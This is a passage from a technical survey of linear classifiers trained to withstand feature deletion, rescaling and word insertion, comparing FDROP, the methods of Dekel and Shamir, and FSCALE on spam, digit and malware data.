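After the first round the learner gives no weight to the deleted feature and relies on the other three, so the attacker deletes one of those. After four rounds the lower bound equals the true objective, and the method has found the same weights as the quadratic program.

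### When the same features vanish from every example

FDROP's attacker chooses which features to delete separately for each message, as a spammer can. A dead pixel in a camera is missing from every image, so it fits the weaker attacker from the previous section, who must delete the same K features from every example.

The learner's problem is still convex, but this attacker can't just total each feature's contributions over all the examples and delete the features with the largest totals. Suppose feature A contributes 5 to a message with a margin of 8, feature B contributes 1 to a second message with a margin of 1.5, and neither contributes to the other message. Deleting A leaves the first message with a margin of 3 and causes no loss. Deleting B lowers the second message's margin to 0.5 and causes a loss of 0.5, although B's total contribution is only a fifth of A's.

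Allowing fractional deletions doesn't help either. The total loss is convex in the deletions, and maximizing a convex function is generally hard because a search can stop at a set of deletions that is only locally the worst. The attacker can try every set if there are few of them, but the experiments often needed a K of 10 or more, and even with 57 features there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10.

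Feature selection, the search for the K most useful features to keep, is harder than FDROP's problem because the learner minimizes over both the weights and the choice of features. The minimum of several convex functions is usually not convex, whereas FDROP's problem uses their maximum, which is always convex. Globerson and Roweis suggested using the attacker's deletions as a guide to which features matter. In their first trials, this worked about as well as InfoGain, a standard method that ranks features by how much information each gives about the label.

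### The obstacle to kernels

An ordinary SVM can draw curved boundaries because its dual depends on the training examples only through their dot products, which a kernel function can replace with another measure of similarity. The learner computes these similarities once, before training. FDROP's dual uses dot products between examples with parts removed, and how much is removed is determined during training, so the similarities can't be computed in advance.

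With a nonlinear kernel, the margin is also no longer a sum with one term per feature, so the attacker's shortcut of deleting the K features with the largest contributions has no obvious equivalent. The chapter notes that one could try to solve for the weights and the deletions together, but that this problem would typically be non-convex and would depend on the kernel. It leaves an algorithm that reliably finds the best solution as an open challenge. The digit experiment of Teo and colleagues could use a kernel because its attacker had only 20 transformations, so the learner could try them all.

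### Tests with deleted features

In the experiments of Globerson and Roweis, the training data were intact and features were missing only from the test data. The simplest test used artificial data with 20 features. A logistic rule generated the labels, with a coefficient of 5 for the first feature and −2 for each of the others, so a learner should rely heavily on the first. The probability that this feature was missing from the test data was varied from 0 to 1. As it rose, the SVM made more errors, while the error rate of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. The attacker in FDROP's training had deleted the first feature from every positive example in which it was present. The test suits FDROP very well, since exactly one feature is at risk and it is the one the attacker prefers.

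The handwritten-digit experiments used the twelve pairs of MNIST digits on which an SVM made more than 5% errors, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. The training set had 50 images of each digit and the test set had 300 images. Each experiment was repeated with 20 random subsets. Between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted from each test image. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

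Pictures of the deleted pixels show that, with 50 deletions, the attacker in FDROP's training removed the strokes that distinguish a 5 from a 3, or a 9 from a 7. The test images had lost pixels at random, which is much less damaging. This difference explains why the best K need not match the number of missing pixels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, accuracy improved only up to K = 25.

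The spam tests used two sets of emails. SpamBase, a public collection, has 4,601 emails described by 57 features. The other set was 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, described by 185 features. The training sets again had 50 examples, and up to 50 features were missing at test time. On SpamBase, FDROP did better than the SVM even when nothing was missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the mail may have changed over time, or that the SVM had overfitted such a small sample. On the private mail, FDROP was better with up to 20 missing features. Beyond that, both filters were wrong about as often as one that puts every message in the more common class.

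These results depend on how Globerson and Roweis chose K. For each level of deletion, they tried different values on 200 separate validation examples and kept the best one. The validation data had lost as many features as the test data, so FDROP was tuned for the level of deletion it would be tested on. They tuned the SVM the same way for fairness, but it has no parameter that corresponds to K. The owner of a real spam filter couldn't choose K this way without knowing how many words spammers will delete.

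### Random damage and worst-case training

Random deletion is also a poor test of a worst-case method. Deleting one of the four features in the earlier table at random gives both the concentrated and the even filter an average margin of 1.95. The concentrated filter has a loss only when the first feature is deleted, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average loss is 0.1, compared with the 0.4 that an attacker would cause.

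van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, compared FDROP with training designed for random damage. Their method minimizes the average loss over all the ways in which features could disappear independently with a given probability. They compute or bound this average with a formula, so they don't need to generate damaged copies. They used all 60,000 MNIST training images and all ten digits, and, like Globerson and Roweis, tuned each method on data with the same share of missing pixels as the test set.

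FDROP's improvement over the ordinary hinge loss was "relatively modest", and average-case training with a logistic loss did better than FDROP at every level of deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst one. That seems right for failing sensors or lost pixels, where the damage is random. Their experiment doesn't show that it holds against an attacker who chooses which pixels to delete. Part of the difference may also come from the loss function, since FDROP used the hinge loss.

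FDROP also lost to another worst-case method, presented in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008). Dekel and Shamir repeated the tests on spam and on the digits 4 and 7, again with 50 training examples and random deletions, and reported a clear advantage over FDROP's published results. Their method limits the size of the largest weight instead of penalizing the sum of squared weights, and it can also give features different values. They describe the original protocol as deleting only non-zero features, a detail that Globerson and Roweis leave out. This restriction makes the test harder, because deleting a blank pixel changes nothing.

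Dekel and Shamir ran a second set of experiments in which an adversary deleted the most valuable features of each test example. The ordinary SVM did badly, but they didn't include FDROP in that comparison, so none of these experiments measured FDROP's accuracy against the attacker it was designed for.

### Mail from other inboxes

The chapter's largest experiment used data from which nothing had been deleted. The data came from a personalized spam filtering competition that Bickel (2006) announced in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*. The training set was 4,000 emails from one inbox, and the test set was 7,500 emails from three others. The vocabulary had 206,908 words. The filters used only the presence or absence of each word, and the chapter scaled every message to the same length so that long emails wouldn't dominate.

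| Method | K | C | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 1.25 | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP | 14 | 1.25 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the filter scores a random spam message higher than a random legitimate one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. FDROP misclassified about 1,000 of the 7,500 messages and the SVM about 1,700.

This is the best evidence for FDROP in the chapter, because the difference between the training and test mail was real. A word that marks spam in one person's inbox may be rare in another's, and a filter that can work without any 14 of its words depends less on the vocabulary of one inbox. But the experiment provides little evidence about spammers, since none of them was reacting to either filter. FDROP's attacker also deletes words from legitimate mail. A spammer can't do this, but training against it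 is a reasonable precaution when the filter moves to a new inbox.

The chapter selected K and C on a separate tuning dataset, which also helped with the choice of K. According to Pfahringer's *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, the tuning data for this task consisted of two mailboxes, with 4,000 and 2,500 labelled messages. Training on the first mailbox and testing on the second would check a value of K under conditions much like those of the final test. The competition also encouraged semi-supervised methods, which learn from both labelled and unlabelled messages, and Pfahringer's own entry used this approach successfully. FDROP learned only from the labelled mail, and the chapter compared it only with an SVM that did the same.

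According to the chapter, the attacker that FDROP assumes can be too strong. FDROP may do worse than an ordinary SVM when no features disappear, or when there are enough training examples to make the extra protection unnecessary. The values of K tried on the validation data therefore include 0, so that the learner can fall back on the SVM.

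## Features of unequal value and features replaced by noise

FDROP counts every deletion equally against the attacker's limit of K, whether the deleted word gives a spam message away or hardly matters. Dekel and Shamir dropped this assumption in 2008 and extended the work with Lin Xiao in a longer version in 2010. In their game, each feature j has a value vⱼ, fixed before training, and the attacker may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. As in FDROP, he knows the classifier and chooses which features to delete separately for each example. If every value is 1 and N equals K, he is the same as FDROP's attacker in the version that allows up to K deletions.

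A feature's value is meant to express how informative the feature is. Dekel and Shamir suggest that the value could instead reflect how expensive the feature is to measure, since some medical tests cost more than others. In their example, the designers of a diagnosis system gave every test to every patient in the training set, but later patients lack some results because their insurance doesn't cover a test or a sample was contaminated. Cost fits the game poorly as a measure of value, because a high value makes a feature harder to delete, whereas an expensive test is probably more likely to be missing.

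### A margin that depends on what is left

Let V be the total value of all d features and V(J) the total value of a set J. After any permitted deletion, the surviving features are worth at least P = V − N. The learner solves this linear program:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and every set J of features that the attacker may leave intact,

- yᵢ(b + Σ_{j in J} wⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ
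- ξᵢ ≥ 0, and −B ≤ wⱼ ≤ B for every feature j.

Here b is a constant that the attacker can't delete, B is a limit on the size of every weight, and ξᵢ is the loss on example i. FDROP requires a margin of 1 after the worst deletion, while this program requires a margin of 1 when the attacker has used his whole budget and a larger one when he has used less. Dekel and Shamir argue that a classifier should be more confident when more of the input is intact, and that this is natural to require when many features carry the same information.

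Suppose four features are each worth 2 and N is 3, so P is 8 − 3 = 5 and the attacker can delete at most one feature. The required margin is 8/5 = 1.6 on the intact example and 6/5 = 1.2 after one deletion. If b is 0 and the contributions are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the intact margin is 2, which is large enough. Deleting the first feature leaves a margin of 1, which is below 1.2, so the loss is 0.2.

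As with the hinge loss, the average loss is at least the fraction of training examples that the attacker can get misclassified. If the attacker can push the margin of example i to zero or below, the surviving features are worth at least P, so V(J)/P is at least 1, and so is ξᵢ.

### From exponentially many constraints to about nd

The program has one constraint for every permitted deletion of features from every example, so there can again be billions of constraints. Dekel and Shamir replace it with a much smaller program. They take the idea from *Compact vs. exponential-size LP relaxations* (Carr and Lancia, 2002), which illustrates a general technique for such replacements.

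With the weights fixed, deleting feature j lowers the margin by its contribution cᵢⱼ but also lowers the required margin by vⱼ/P, so the attacker gains cᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P. The attacker chooses the deletions that give the largest total gain within the budget. This is a knapsack problem, like packing the most useful items into a bag of limited capacity, and it is hard to solve exactly when there are many items of different sizes.

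It becomes easy if he may delete fractions of features. He then sorts the features by contribution per unit of value, cᵢⱼ/vⱼ, and deletes from the top of the list for as long as a deletion gains him something and his budget lasts. At most one feature ends up partly deleted. This relaxed problem is a linear program, so the learner can replace it with its dual, as in FDROP. The constraints for example i become

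- P zᵢ − Σⱼ uᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ
- cᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ zᵢvⱼ − uᵢⱼ for every feature j
- zᵢ, uᵢⱼ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The number zᵢ is a threshold on the attacker's gain per unit of value, and uᵢⱼ measures how far feature j falls below it. The numbers of variables and constraints both grow in proportion to nd.

Deleting a fraction of a feature can help the attacker here, unlike in FDROP. In the example above, he has 1 unit of budget left after deleting the first feature, enough to delete half of the second. The margin falls to 0.6 and the required margin falls to 1, so the loss is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

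The approximation theorem of Dekel and Shamir covers both cases. The small program never understates the loss, since an attacker who can delete fractions of features can also delete whole ones. If all values are 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the two programs have the same minimum. The supporting lemma states the condition on N, but the theorem omits it. For any other values, the minima differ by at most B, provided that no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value. The proof restores the one partly deleted feature, which reduces the attacker's damage by at most that feature's contribution, and the contribution can't exceed B.

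Whether a gap of B matters depends on the data. A classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of V/P, which is 2 if the attacker can delete half of the total value. In that case, the theorem gives almost no information if B is close to 2. The theorem is useful when the classifier can rely on hundreds of features, each with only a small weight.

### Why the largest weight is capped

Dekel and Shamir replace FDROP's penalty on squared weights with this limit on the largest weight (the L-infinity norm of the weight vector). Weights below the limit incur no penalty, so nothing discourages the learner from using every informative feature. With a penalty on squared weights, the learner may give one strong feature a large weight and its weaker substitutes very little. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero. The resulting classifier is called sparse, and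 a few well-chosen deletions can remove everything it relies on.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, explain that the cap is the right choice when the attacker can change a message's features only by a limited total amount. If that total is 1, he does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by that weight. In the previous section, the concentrated filter had weights of 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the even filter had four weights of 0.65. On a message with all four features equal to 1, the attacker lowers the margin of the concentrated filter by 2 and that of the even filter by 0.65. Deleting K features that are no larger than 1 changes the input by a total of at most K, so it lowers the margin by at most K times the largest weight.

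An attacker who makes a small change to every feature does damage in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 2.6 for both filters, so spreading the weights evenly gives no protection. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that sparse weights can even help linear classifiers against this attacker. Sparse classifiers are therefore fragile only against attackers who change a few features a lot, as spammers usually do.

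Demontis and colleagues tested several penalties on spam and on PDF files containing malware, with an attacker who changed as few words or keywords as possible. The SVM with a cap on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. Sparse classifiers need fewer resources to run on small devices, so the researchers also tried combining the cap with the sparsity penalty. The resulting classifier was still reasonably secure and had far fewer non-zero weights.

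A single cap on the weights treats all features alike, regardless of how easily an attacker can change each one. Sec-SVM, a malware classifier described in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), gives each weight its own lower and upper limits, chosen for the application. It also keeps the penalty on squared weights.

### A Perceptron with clipped weights

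The small linear program is still large. Dekel and Shamir wrote a special solver for it, whose running time grows as nd² and whose memory use grows as nd, and they needed a server with 16 GB of memory to run it on MNIST. Their other method avoids the program altogether. It adapts the Perceptron, a learning rule from 1958 that goes through the examples one at a time:

1. Start with b and all weights at zero.
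2. For the next example, let the attacker delete the permitted set of features that causes the largest loss, max(0, V(J)/P − the margin that is left).
3. If the loss is positive, add yτxⱼ to the weight of every surviving feature and yτ to b. The weights of the deleted features stay as they are.
4. Clip the results, so that anything above B becomes B and anything below −B becomes −B.

The step size τ is B√((d + 1)/(2n)). The final classifier uses the average of the weights from all the steps.

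Clipping spreads the weight over more features. If B is 0.5 and an update would raise the weight of "pills" from 0.45 to 0.55, the weight stops at 0.5. Later updates can still raise the weights of "free" and other words until the margin is large enough without "pills".

For any sequence of examples in which the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, the average loss during the pass exceeds that of the best fixed classifier within the limits by at most B√(2(d + 1)/n). With 57 features and 4,000 examples, this is 0.17B. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and those of the best classifier, which is at most (d + 1)B² at the start. Each update after a loss reduces this squared distance by at least 2τ times the amount by which the current classifier's loss on that example exceeds the best classifier's, minus 2τ². Clipping can't increase it, because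 the best classifier is also within the limits. Since the squared distance can't become negative, the total excess loss is bounded.

This guarantee applies to the weights as they change during training. The averaging step extends it to the final classifier and to new examples, if the training examples are independent and come from the same source. Dekel and Shamir found that the two methods performed about equally well overall. The linear program seemed more accurate when features were deleted, and the Perceptron did better when noise replaced them. They consider the Perceptron more practical because it is simpler and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of examples.

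### Noise in place of missing features

Damage can distort a feature instead of setting it to zero. Dekel and Shamir give the example of a fingerprint scanner that controls a door. A user with greasy fingers leaves a smudge, and from then on the features measured under the smudge are distorted or missing.

In the model of this damage, the attacker picks N features, all of value 1, and random noise replaces each of them. The attacker does not control the noise's values. Features and noise both lie between −1 and 1 and have a mean of zero, and b is zero. The noise then pushes the score up about as often as down, and much of it cancels out.

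The theorem makes this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random terms is likely to stray from its mean. Each noisy feature adds a term between −B and B to the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the noise lowers the margin by less than

B√(2N ln(1/δ)).

If the intact features alone supply at least this margin, the classifier is right with probability at least 1 − δ. More generally, its error rate under noise is at most δ plus the share of examples on which the attacker can push the margin of the intact features below the level required of them. That level is the expression above, multiplied by V(J)/P. (The 2008 version asked for only half as large a margin, which is too little for Hoeffding's inequality to give a probability of δ.)

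For 25 noisy features and δ = 0.01, the expression is 15.2B, while the worst possible noise would lower the margin by 25B. With fewer than about 9 noisy features, the expression exceeds NB, the most that noise could lower the margin, so the theorem adds nothing. The theorem is more useful for large problems. Suppose noise replaces a quarter of the features and each intact feature contributes 0.3B on average.

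| Features | Replaced by noise | Margin from intact features | Margin needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 22.5B | 15.2B |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,250B | 152B |

The intact margin grows in proportion to the number of features, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Dekel and Shamir conclude that, with enough redundant features, a classifier that withstands deletion also withstands noise. This doesn't extend to an attacker who chooses the new values. He can make every replaced feature count against the true label, so the changes don't cancel and the damage can reach NB. Good-word attacks on spam filters work this way.

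### The greedy attacker and the synthetic tests

In the experiments of 2010, a simulated attacker sorts the features of each test example by contribution per unit of value, y wⱼxⱼ/vⱼ, and goes down the list from the largest. He takes a feature if its contribution is positive and he can still afford it. The program then sets the chosen features to zero or, in the noise tests, replaces them with Gaussian noise that has the feature's own mean and variance. (Such noise is unbounded and its mean need not be zero, so the theorem above doesn't strictly cover these tests.)

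This greedy choice is the worst possible deletion when all features have equal value, but it may not be when their values differ. Suppose the budget is 10, one feature has a value of 1 and a contribution of 0.2, and another has a value of 10 and a contribution of 1.5. The greedy attacker deletes the first feature, because it contributes 0.2 per unit of value and the second only 0.15. The remaining budget of 9 is then too small to delete the second, which would have done far more damage. The measured error rates can therefore be lower than the true worst case.

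In one synthetic test, Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and added two more features that were exact copies of the label. They gave the copies a value of 10 each and the other features a value of 1 each. With one copy removed from the test data, neither an ordinary SVM nor the linear program made any errors. With both removed, the SVM's error rate was 0.477, almost as bad as guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. The linear program with N = 20 had an error rate of 0.22, close to the unavoidable 0.2 caused by the flipped labels.

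The budget of 20 is exactly enough to delete both copies, so the learner had trained against the same deletion it faced in the test. The comparison did not include FDROP, whose attacker could also have deleted both copies with K = 2. The test therefore shows the benefit of training against deletion, but not of using unequal values.

A further test, which did include FDROP, used 40 features computed from three underlying numbers. Any three features would have been enough to separate the classes, but the test added more noise to some features than to others. The linear program and FDROP did about equally well when features were deleted, and both beat the SVM. The linear program did better than FDROP when features were replaced by noise.

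### Results on real data

The main experiments used four public datasets. For the two sets of digit images, Dekel and Shamir trained a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of digits and averaged the results. They trained FDROP with the stochastic gradient method of Teo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Features | Linear program and Perceptron under deletion | Under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (569 tumours) | 10 | Level with FDROP, better than the SVM | No clear difference between any of the methods |
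| Spam (4,601 emails) | 57 | Level with FDROP, better than the SVM | Level with FDROP, better than the SVM |
| USPS (9,298 digits) | 256 | Better than FDROP and the SVM | Better than FDROP and the SVM |
| MNIST (70,000 digits) | 784 | Better than FDROP and the SVM | Better than FDROP and the SVM |

The earlier tests measured FDROP only against random deletions. In these tests, an attacker deliberately deleted the features whose loss would do the most damage, and FDROP outperformed the SVM on the breast and spam data.

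Dekel and Shamir attribute the pattern to redundancy. A method that spreads its weight across features can improve only slightly on FDROP when the data has 10 or 57 features, but it can improve more when the data has hundreds of pixels with overlapping information.

### Whether the budget favours the linear program

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the linear program and the Perceptron used the same feature values vⱼ as the simulated attacker's budget, while FDROP assumed that every feature had the same value. Dekel and Shamir computed the values from the training data. For each feature, they found the threshold that gives the most information about the label, used that amount of information as the feature's value, and rescaled the values to add up to d.

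On MNIST this difference could be large. With a budget of 10, the attacker could delete two central pixels worth 5 each or fifty pixels near the edge worth 0.2 each. FDROP is trained against a single number of deletions, K, whereas the other two methods were given the exact value of each pixel. Setting K to 2 leaves out most of the deletions possible at the edge, while setting it to 50 guards against the loss of fifty central pixels, which would exceed the attacker's budget.

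The results fit this explanation at least as well as the one based on redundancy. The methods tied on the spam data, where Dekel and Shamir report that most values were about equal. They also tied under deletion in the synthetic test with 40 features, even though its redundancy was very high. The linear program won on the digit images, but these have both more redundancy and more unequal values, so we can't tell from those results which of the two was the cause.

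Some of the linear program's advantage is probably real, because it also beat FDROP's published results in the 2008 comparison on random deletions, where the number of deleted features was fixed regardless of their values. The cap on the weights may explain that result. But those tests had only 50 training examples, and the 2010 spam test, which had a deliberate attacker, ended in a tie.

A fair comparison would give FDROP the same feature values. This would take only a small change, since FDROP's attacker could also sort features by contribution per unit of value. Another fair comparison would train the linear program with equal values and test it against the weighted attacker. Dekel and Shamir report neither experiment.

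They report that when all MNIST pixels are equally hard to attack, an attacker who can corrupt only a small number of them defeats all the classifiers, including FDROP and their own. The robustness on MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that informative pixels are harder to attack. They defend this assumption by pointing out that a designer could put more reliable sensors where the important pixels are. That is reasonable for a camera, but a spammer can misspell an informative word such as "pills" as easily as any other.

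Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) instead start from the attacker's expenses in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They study attackers such as fraudsters, who pay a different price to change each feature of a transaction and have a limited total budget. The defender needs only a lower bound on these prices, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The information a feature carries about the label provides no such bound. If the cost of deleting a word is based on that information and exceeds what a spammer really pays, he can afford deletions that the filter wasn't trained to withstand.

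## Rescaling and insertion of features

Deleting words is only half of what spammers do to get past a filter. They also pad their messages with ordinary vocabulary. Teo and colleagues wanted a filter that would withstand both habits, and they treated padding as an increase in word counts. Their method, FSCALE, lets the attacker multiply the counts of up to K words by factors between l and u. He can replace x with any vector

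(α₁x₁, …, α_d x_d), where l ≤ αⱼ ≤ u for every feature j and αⱼ differs from 1 for at most K features.

As in FDROP, he knows the weights and chooses the words and factors separately for each training example.

### Finding the worst rescaling

The change in the margin from rescaling feature j, (αⱼ − 1)cⱼ, is linear in αⱼ, so the worst factor is always one of the two limits. If the contribution cⱼ is positive, the attacker multiplies by l and lowers the margin by (1 − l)cⱼ. If it is negative, he multiplies by u and lowers the margin by (u − 1)|cⱼ|. The damage from different words adds up, so he wants the K words with the most damage. The algorithm of Teo and colleagues finds them as follows:

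1. Compute all the contributions and sort them from the most negative to the most positive.
2. Compare the damage from multiplying the lowest contribution on the list by u with the damage from multiplying the highest by l.
3. Make the more harmful change, take that word off the list, and return to step 2 until K words have changed.

Only the two ends of the list need checking, because the damage grows as a contribution moves away from zero in either direction. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as d log d.

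Suppose a message has contributions of 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so its margin is 2, and let K = 1, l = 0.5 and u = 8. Shrinking the largest contribution from 2 to 1 lowers the margin by 1, while inflating the negative one from −0.5 to −4 lowers it by 3.5. The attacker therefore inflates the negative contribution, which reduces the margin to −1.5 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 2.5. With K = 2, he would also halve the largest contribution, reducing the margin to −2.5.

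With these limits, the attacker can do 14 times as much damage by changing a negative contribution as by changing a positive one of the same size (7 versus 0.5). He therefore uses most of his changes to repeat words that already count toward the wrong class.

Setting l = 0 and u = 1 turns FSCALE into feature deletion. Once no positive contributions are left, the algorithm only multiplies features by 1, which changes nothing. The attacker therefore deletes at most K features, rather than exactly K as in the original quadratic program for FDROP.

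### FSCALE on the competition mail

Teo and colleagues tested FSCALE on the three test inboxes from the 2006 competition, with parameters chosen on the tuning data.

| Loss | K | l | u | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | – | – | – | 74.75% | 83.63% |
| FDROP | 14 | 0 | 1 | 81.73% | 87.79% |
| FSCALE | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 83.71% | 89.14% |

FSCALE misclassified about 1,220 of the 7,500 messages, FDROP 1,370 and the ordinary hinge loss 1,890. Teo and colleagues compared each robust method with the hinge loss using McNemar's test, which uses only the messages that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right, and obtained p-values below 10⁻³². They don't report a test between FSCALE and FDROP, but a difference of about 150 messages would give a p-value of roughly 0.004 even in the least favourable case, where the two filters never misclassify the same message. Chance is therefore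 unlikely to explain the difference on these three inboxes, but three inboxes are few, and FSCALE had two more parameters to tune.

The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues reports 86.63% for FDROP on the same mail, which is higher than FSCALE's result here. It attributes the 4.9-point increase in FDROP's accuracy to different preprocessing. Teo and colleagues gained 2 points by moving from FDROP to FSCALE, so how a filter represents its mail can evidently matter more than which of these two attackers it trains against. The chapter gives no result for FSCALE, and a factor of 8 would be hard to interpret there because the filter records only whether a word is present.

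### Zero times eight

A more serious limitation is that FSCALE covers repeating words already in a message but not inserting new ones, because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero.

The invented filter has weights of 1.5 for "pills", 0.5 for "free", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "thesis", so a spam message that contains "pills" twice and "free" once has a margin of 3.5. With K = 1, l = 0.5 and u = 8, the worst that FSCALE's attacker can do is halve the count of "pills", which leaves a margin of 2 and no loss. FSCALE would therefore not correct the filter's weights for this message, even though a real spammer could add "thesis" twice, which lowers the margin to −0.5 and gets the message past the filter.

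FSCALE gives little protection against the insertion of words that are rare in spam, which are the words most useful to a spammer. If "thesis" never occurs in the training spam, its contribution to every spam message is zero, and rescaling spam gives the learner no reason to avoid a large negative weight. The attacker can also shrink the word's contribution in legitimate mail, which gives the learner some reason to limit the weight, but with l = 0.5 he can only halve that contribution. In the good-word attacks described earlier, words that were common in ordinary text and rare in spam worked best. FSCALE's better accuracy on the competition mail is therefore more likely to come from tolerating differences in word frequency between inboxes than from resisting inserted words.

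### A game with added words

To model insertion, the attacker has to add counts instead of multiplying them. Let him add δⱼ copies of word j to a spam message, where δⱼ is zero or positive. Legitimate mail stays as it is, because its senders aren't trying to evade the filter. (*The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* recommends the same restriction for malware, where only the malicious programs have a reason to change.) The margin of the edited spam message is

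w·x + Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ,

so only words with negative weights are worth adding. If he may add up to m copies each of up to K different words, he picks the K most negative weights, and the margin falls by

D(w) = m × (the sum of the K largest values of max(0, −wⱼ)).

The worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − w·x + D(w)) for a spam message and the ordinary hinge loss for a legitimate one.

D(w) does not depend on the message x, so the same insertions are best for every spam message, and the attack moves all of the spam by the same amount in the same direction. Requiring the attacker to choose one set of features for all the examples therefore makes no difference here, although it made a great difference with deletion.

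This also keeps the learner's problem small. D(w) is the maximum of several linear functions of the weights, which makes it convex, and the threshold argument used for FDROP turns the game into a quadratic program:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − w·xᵢ + D for every spam message, ξᵢ ≥ 1 + w·xᵢ for every legitimate one, and ξᵢ ≥ 0
- D ≥ m(Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ)
- z + vⱼ ≥ −wⱼ, vⱼ ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 for every word j.

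The insertion game needs one variable vⱼ for every word in the vocabulary, about 207,000 for the competition mail, whereas FDROP needs one for every word in every message.

### What limits the spammer

The result depends on how the game restricts the attacker. The table shows the effect of four different limits on the message with "pills" twice and "free" once, which has a margin of 3.5 before the attack.

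| Limit | Best insertion | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One new word, at most two copies | "thesis" twice | −0.5 |
| Two new words, at most two copies each | "thesis" twice and "meeting" twice | −2.5 |
| Three added words in total | "thesis" three times | −2.5 |
| A budget of 4, with "thesis" costing 4 a copy and "meeting" 1 | "meeting" four times | −0.5 |

An attacker who can add at most T words in total repeats the word with the most negative weight T times. The damage is T times the size of that weight, so the right defence is to cap the largest weight, though only negative weights need the cap. The SVM with capped weights held up best in the PDF malware tests by Demontis and colleagues. Those were tests against insertion, because the attacker could only increase keyword counts, up to a fixed maximum for each keyword.

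The last row uses the linear cost function of Lowd and Meek, which assigns a cost aⱼ to each unit of change in feature j. The attacker adds copies of the word that lowers the margin most per unit of cost, so the margin falls by his budget times the largest value of −wⱼ/aⱼ, apart from rounding to whole copies.

A realistic K for insertion could be much higher than the 10 or 14 that worked best on the competition mail, since some good-word attacks needed more than a hundred words.

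Many filters also normalize for document length. Suppose a filter divides each score by the number of words in the message. The three-word message then scores 3.5/3, or about 1.17, and adding "thesis" twice changes its score to −0.5/5 = −0.1. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, so normalization makes a filter that blocks every score above zero no harder to fool. A filter with a threshold of 1 becomes easier to fool, because adding a single word with a weight of zero lowers the score to 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the message gets through.

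Normalization limits the damage a spammer can do by adding words, because the message's score is an average and can't fall below the most negative weight. The worst-case loss is therefore bounded. It is also still convex in the weights, because each edited message is a fixed vector once the filter has scaled it. But each added word changes the effect of all the others, so when the number of added words isn't fixed, the attacker can't find his best reply by looking at the weights one at a time.

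### Filters that record only presence

If a filter ignores how often a word appears, every edit switches a feature from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Removing a word that is present lowers the margin by ywⱼ, and inserting one that is absent lowers it by −ywⱼ. An attacker with K edits chooses the K largest of these values, leaving out any that are negative. In a spam message, the attacker removes words with positive weights and adds words with negative ones, and both kinds of edit count toward the same budget.

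*Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) solves a harder version of this game. Its classifier labels linked objects jointly, so a change to one object can affect the predicted labels of its neighbours. The derivation follows the same steps as the one for FDROP and also ends in a convex quadratic program. The resulting weights are optimal against the worst permitted edits, and Torkamani and Lowd report that training this way can improve accuracy even without an attacker.

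Counting edits overstates the effort that some substitutions require. Replacing a word with a synonym counts as one removal and one insertion, although it may take the spammer almost no effort. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, argue that measuring an attack by its distance from the original message fails to account for such substitutions, and they propose a cost function that treats some features as equivalent.

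### Words repeated without limit

If the spammer can repeat a word as often as he likes, limiting the number of different words does not protect a linear filter. He can defeat it with a single word that has a negative weight, so the learner's only safe choice is to make every weight zero or positive, which means ignoring all evidence that a message is legitimate.

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) instead changes how the classifier computes the score. It uses a truncated inner product, which discards the k largest and k smallest products wⱼxⱼ and adds up the rest. If a spammer adds "thesis" a hundred times to the message above, the products are 3, 0.5, 0 and −200. With k = 1, the classifier discards 3 and −200, gets a score of 0.5, and still marks the message as spam.

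According to *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), a truncated classifier under attack performs almost as well as the best classifier does without an attacker, if the number of features d is very large and the attacker changes at most about √d of them (100 out of 10,000, for example). The result suits data in which many features each carry a little information. But in a bag of words most products are zero, so truncation tends to remove the few words that matter. Even without an attack, truncation lowers the score of the example from 3.5 to 0.5.

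### An SVM trained against displaced spam

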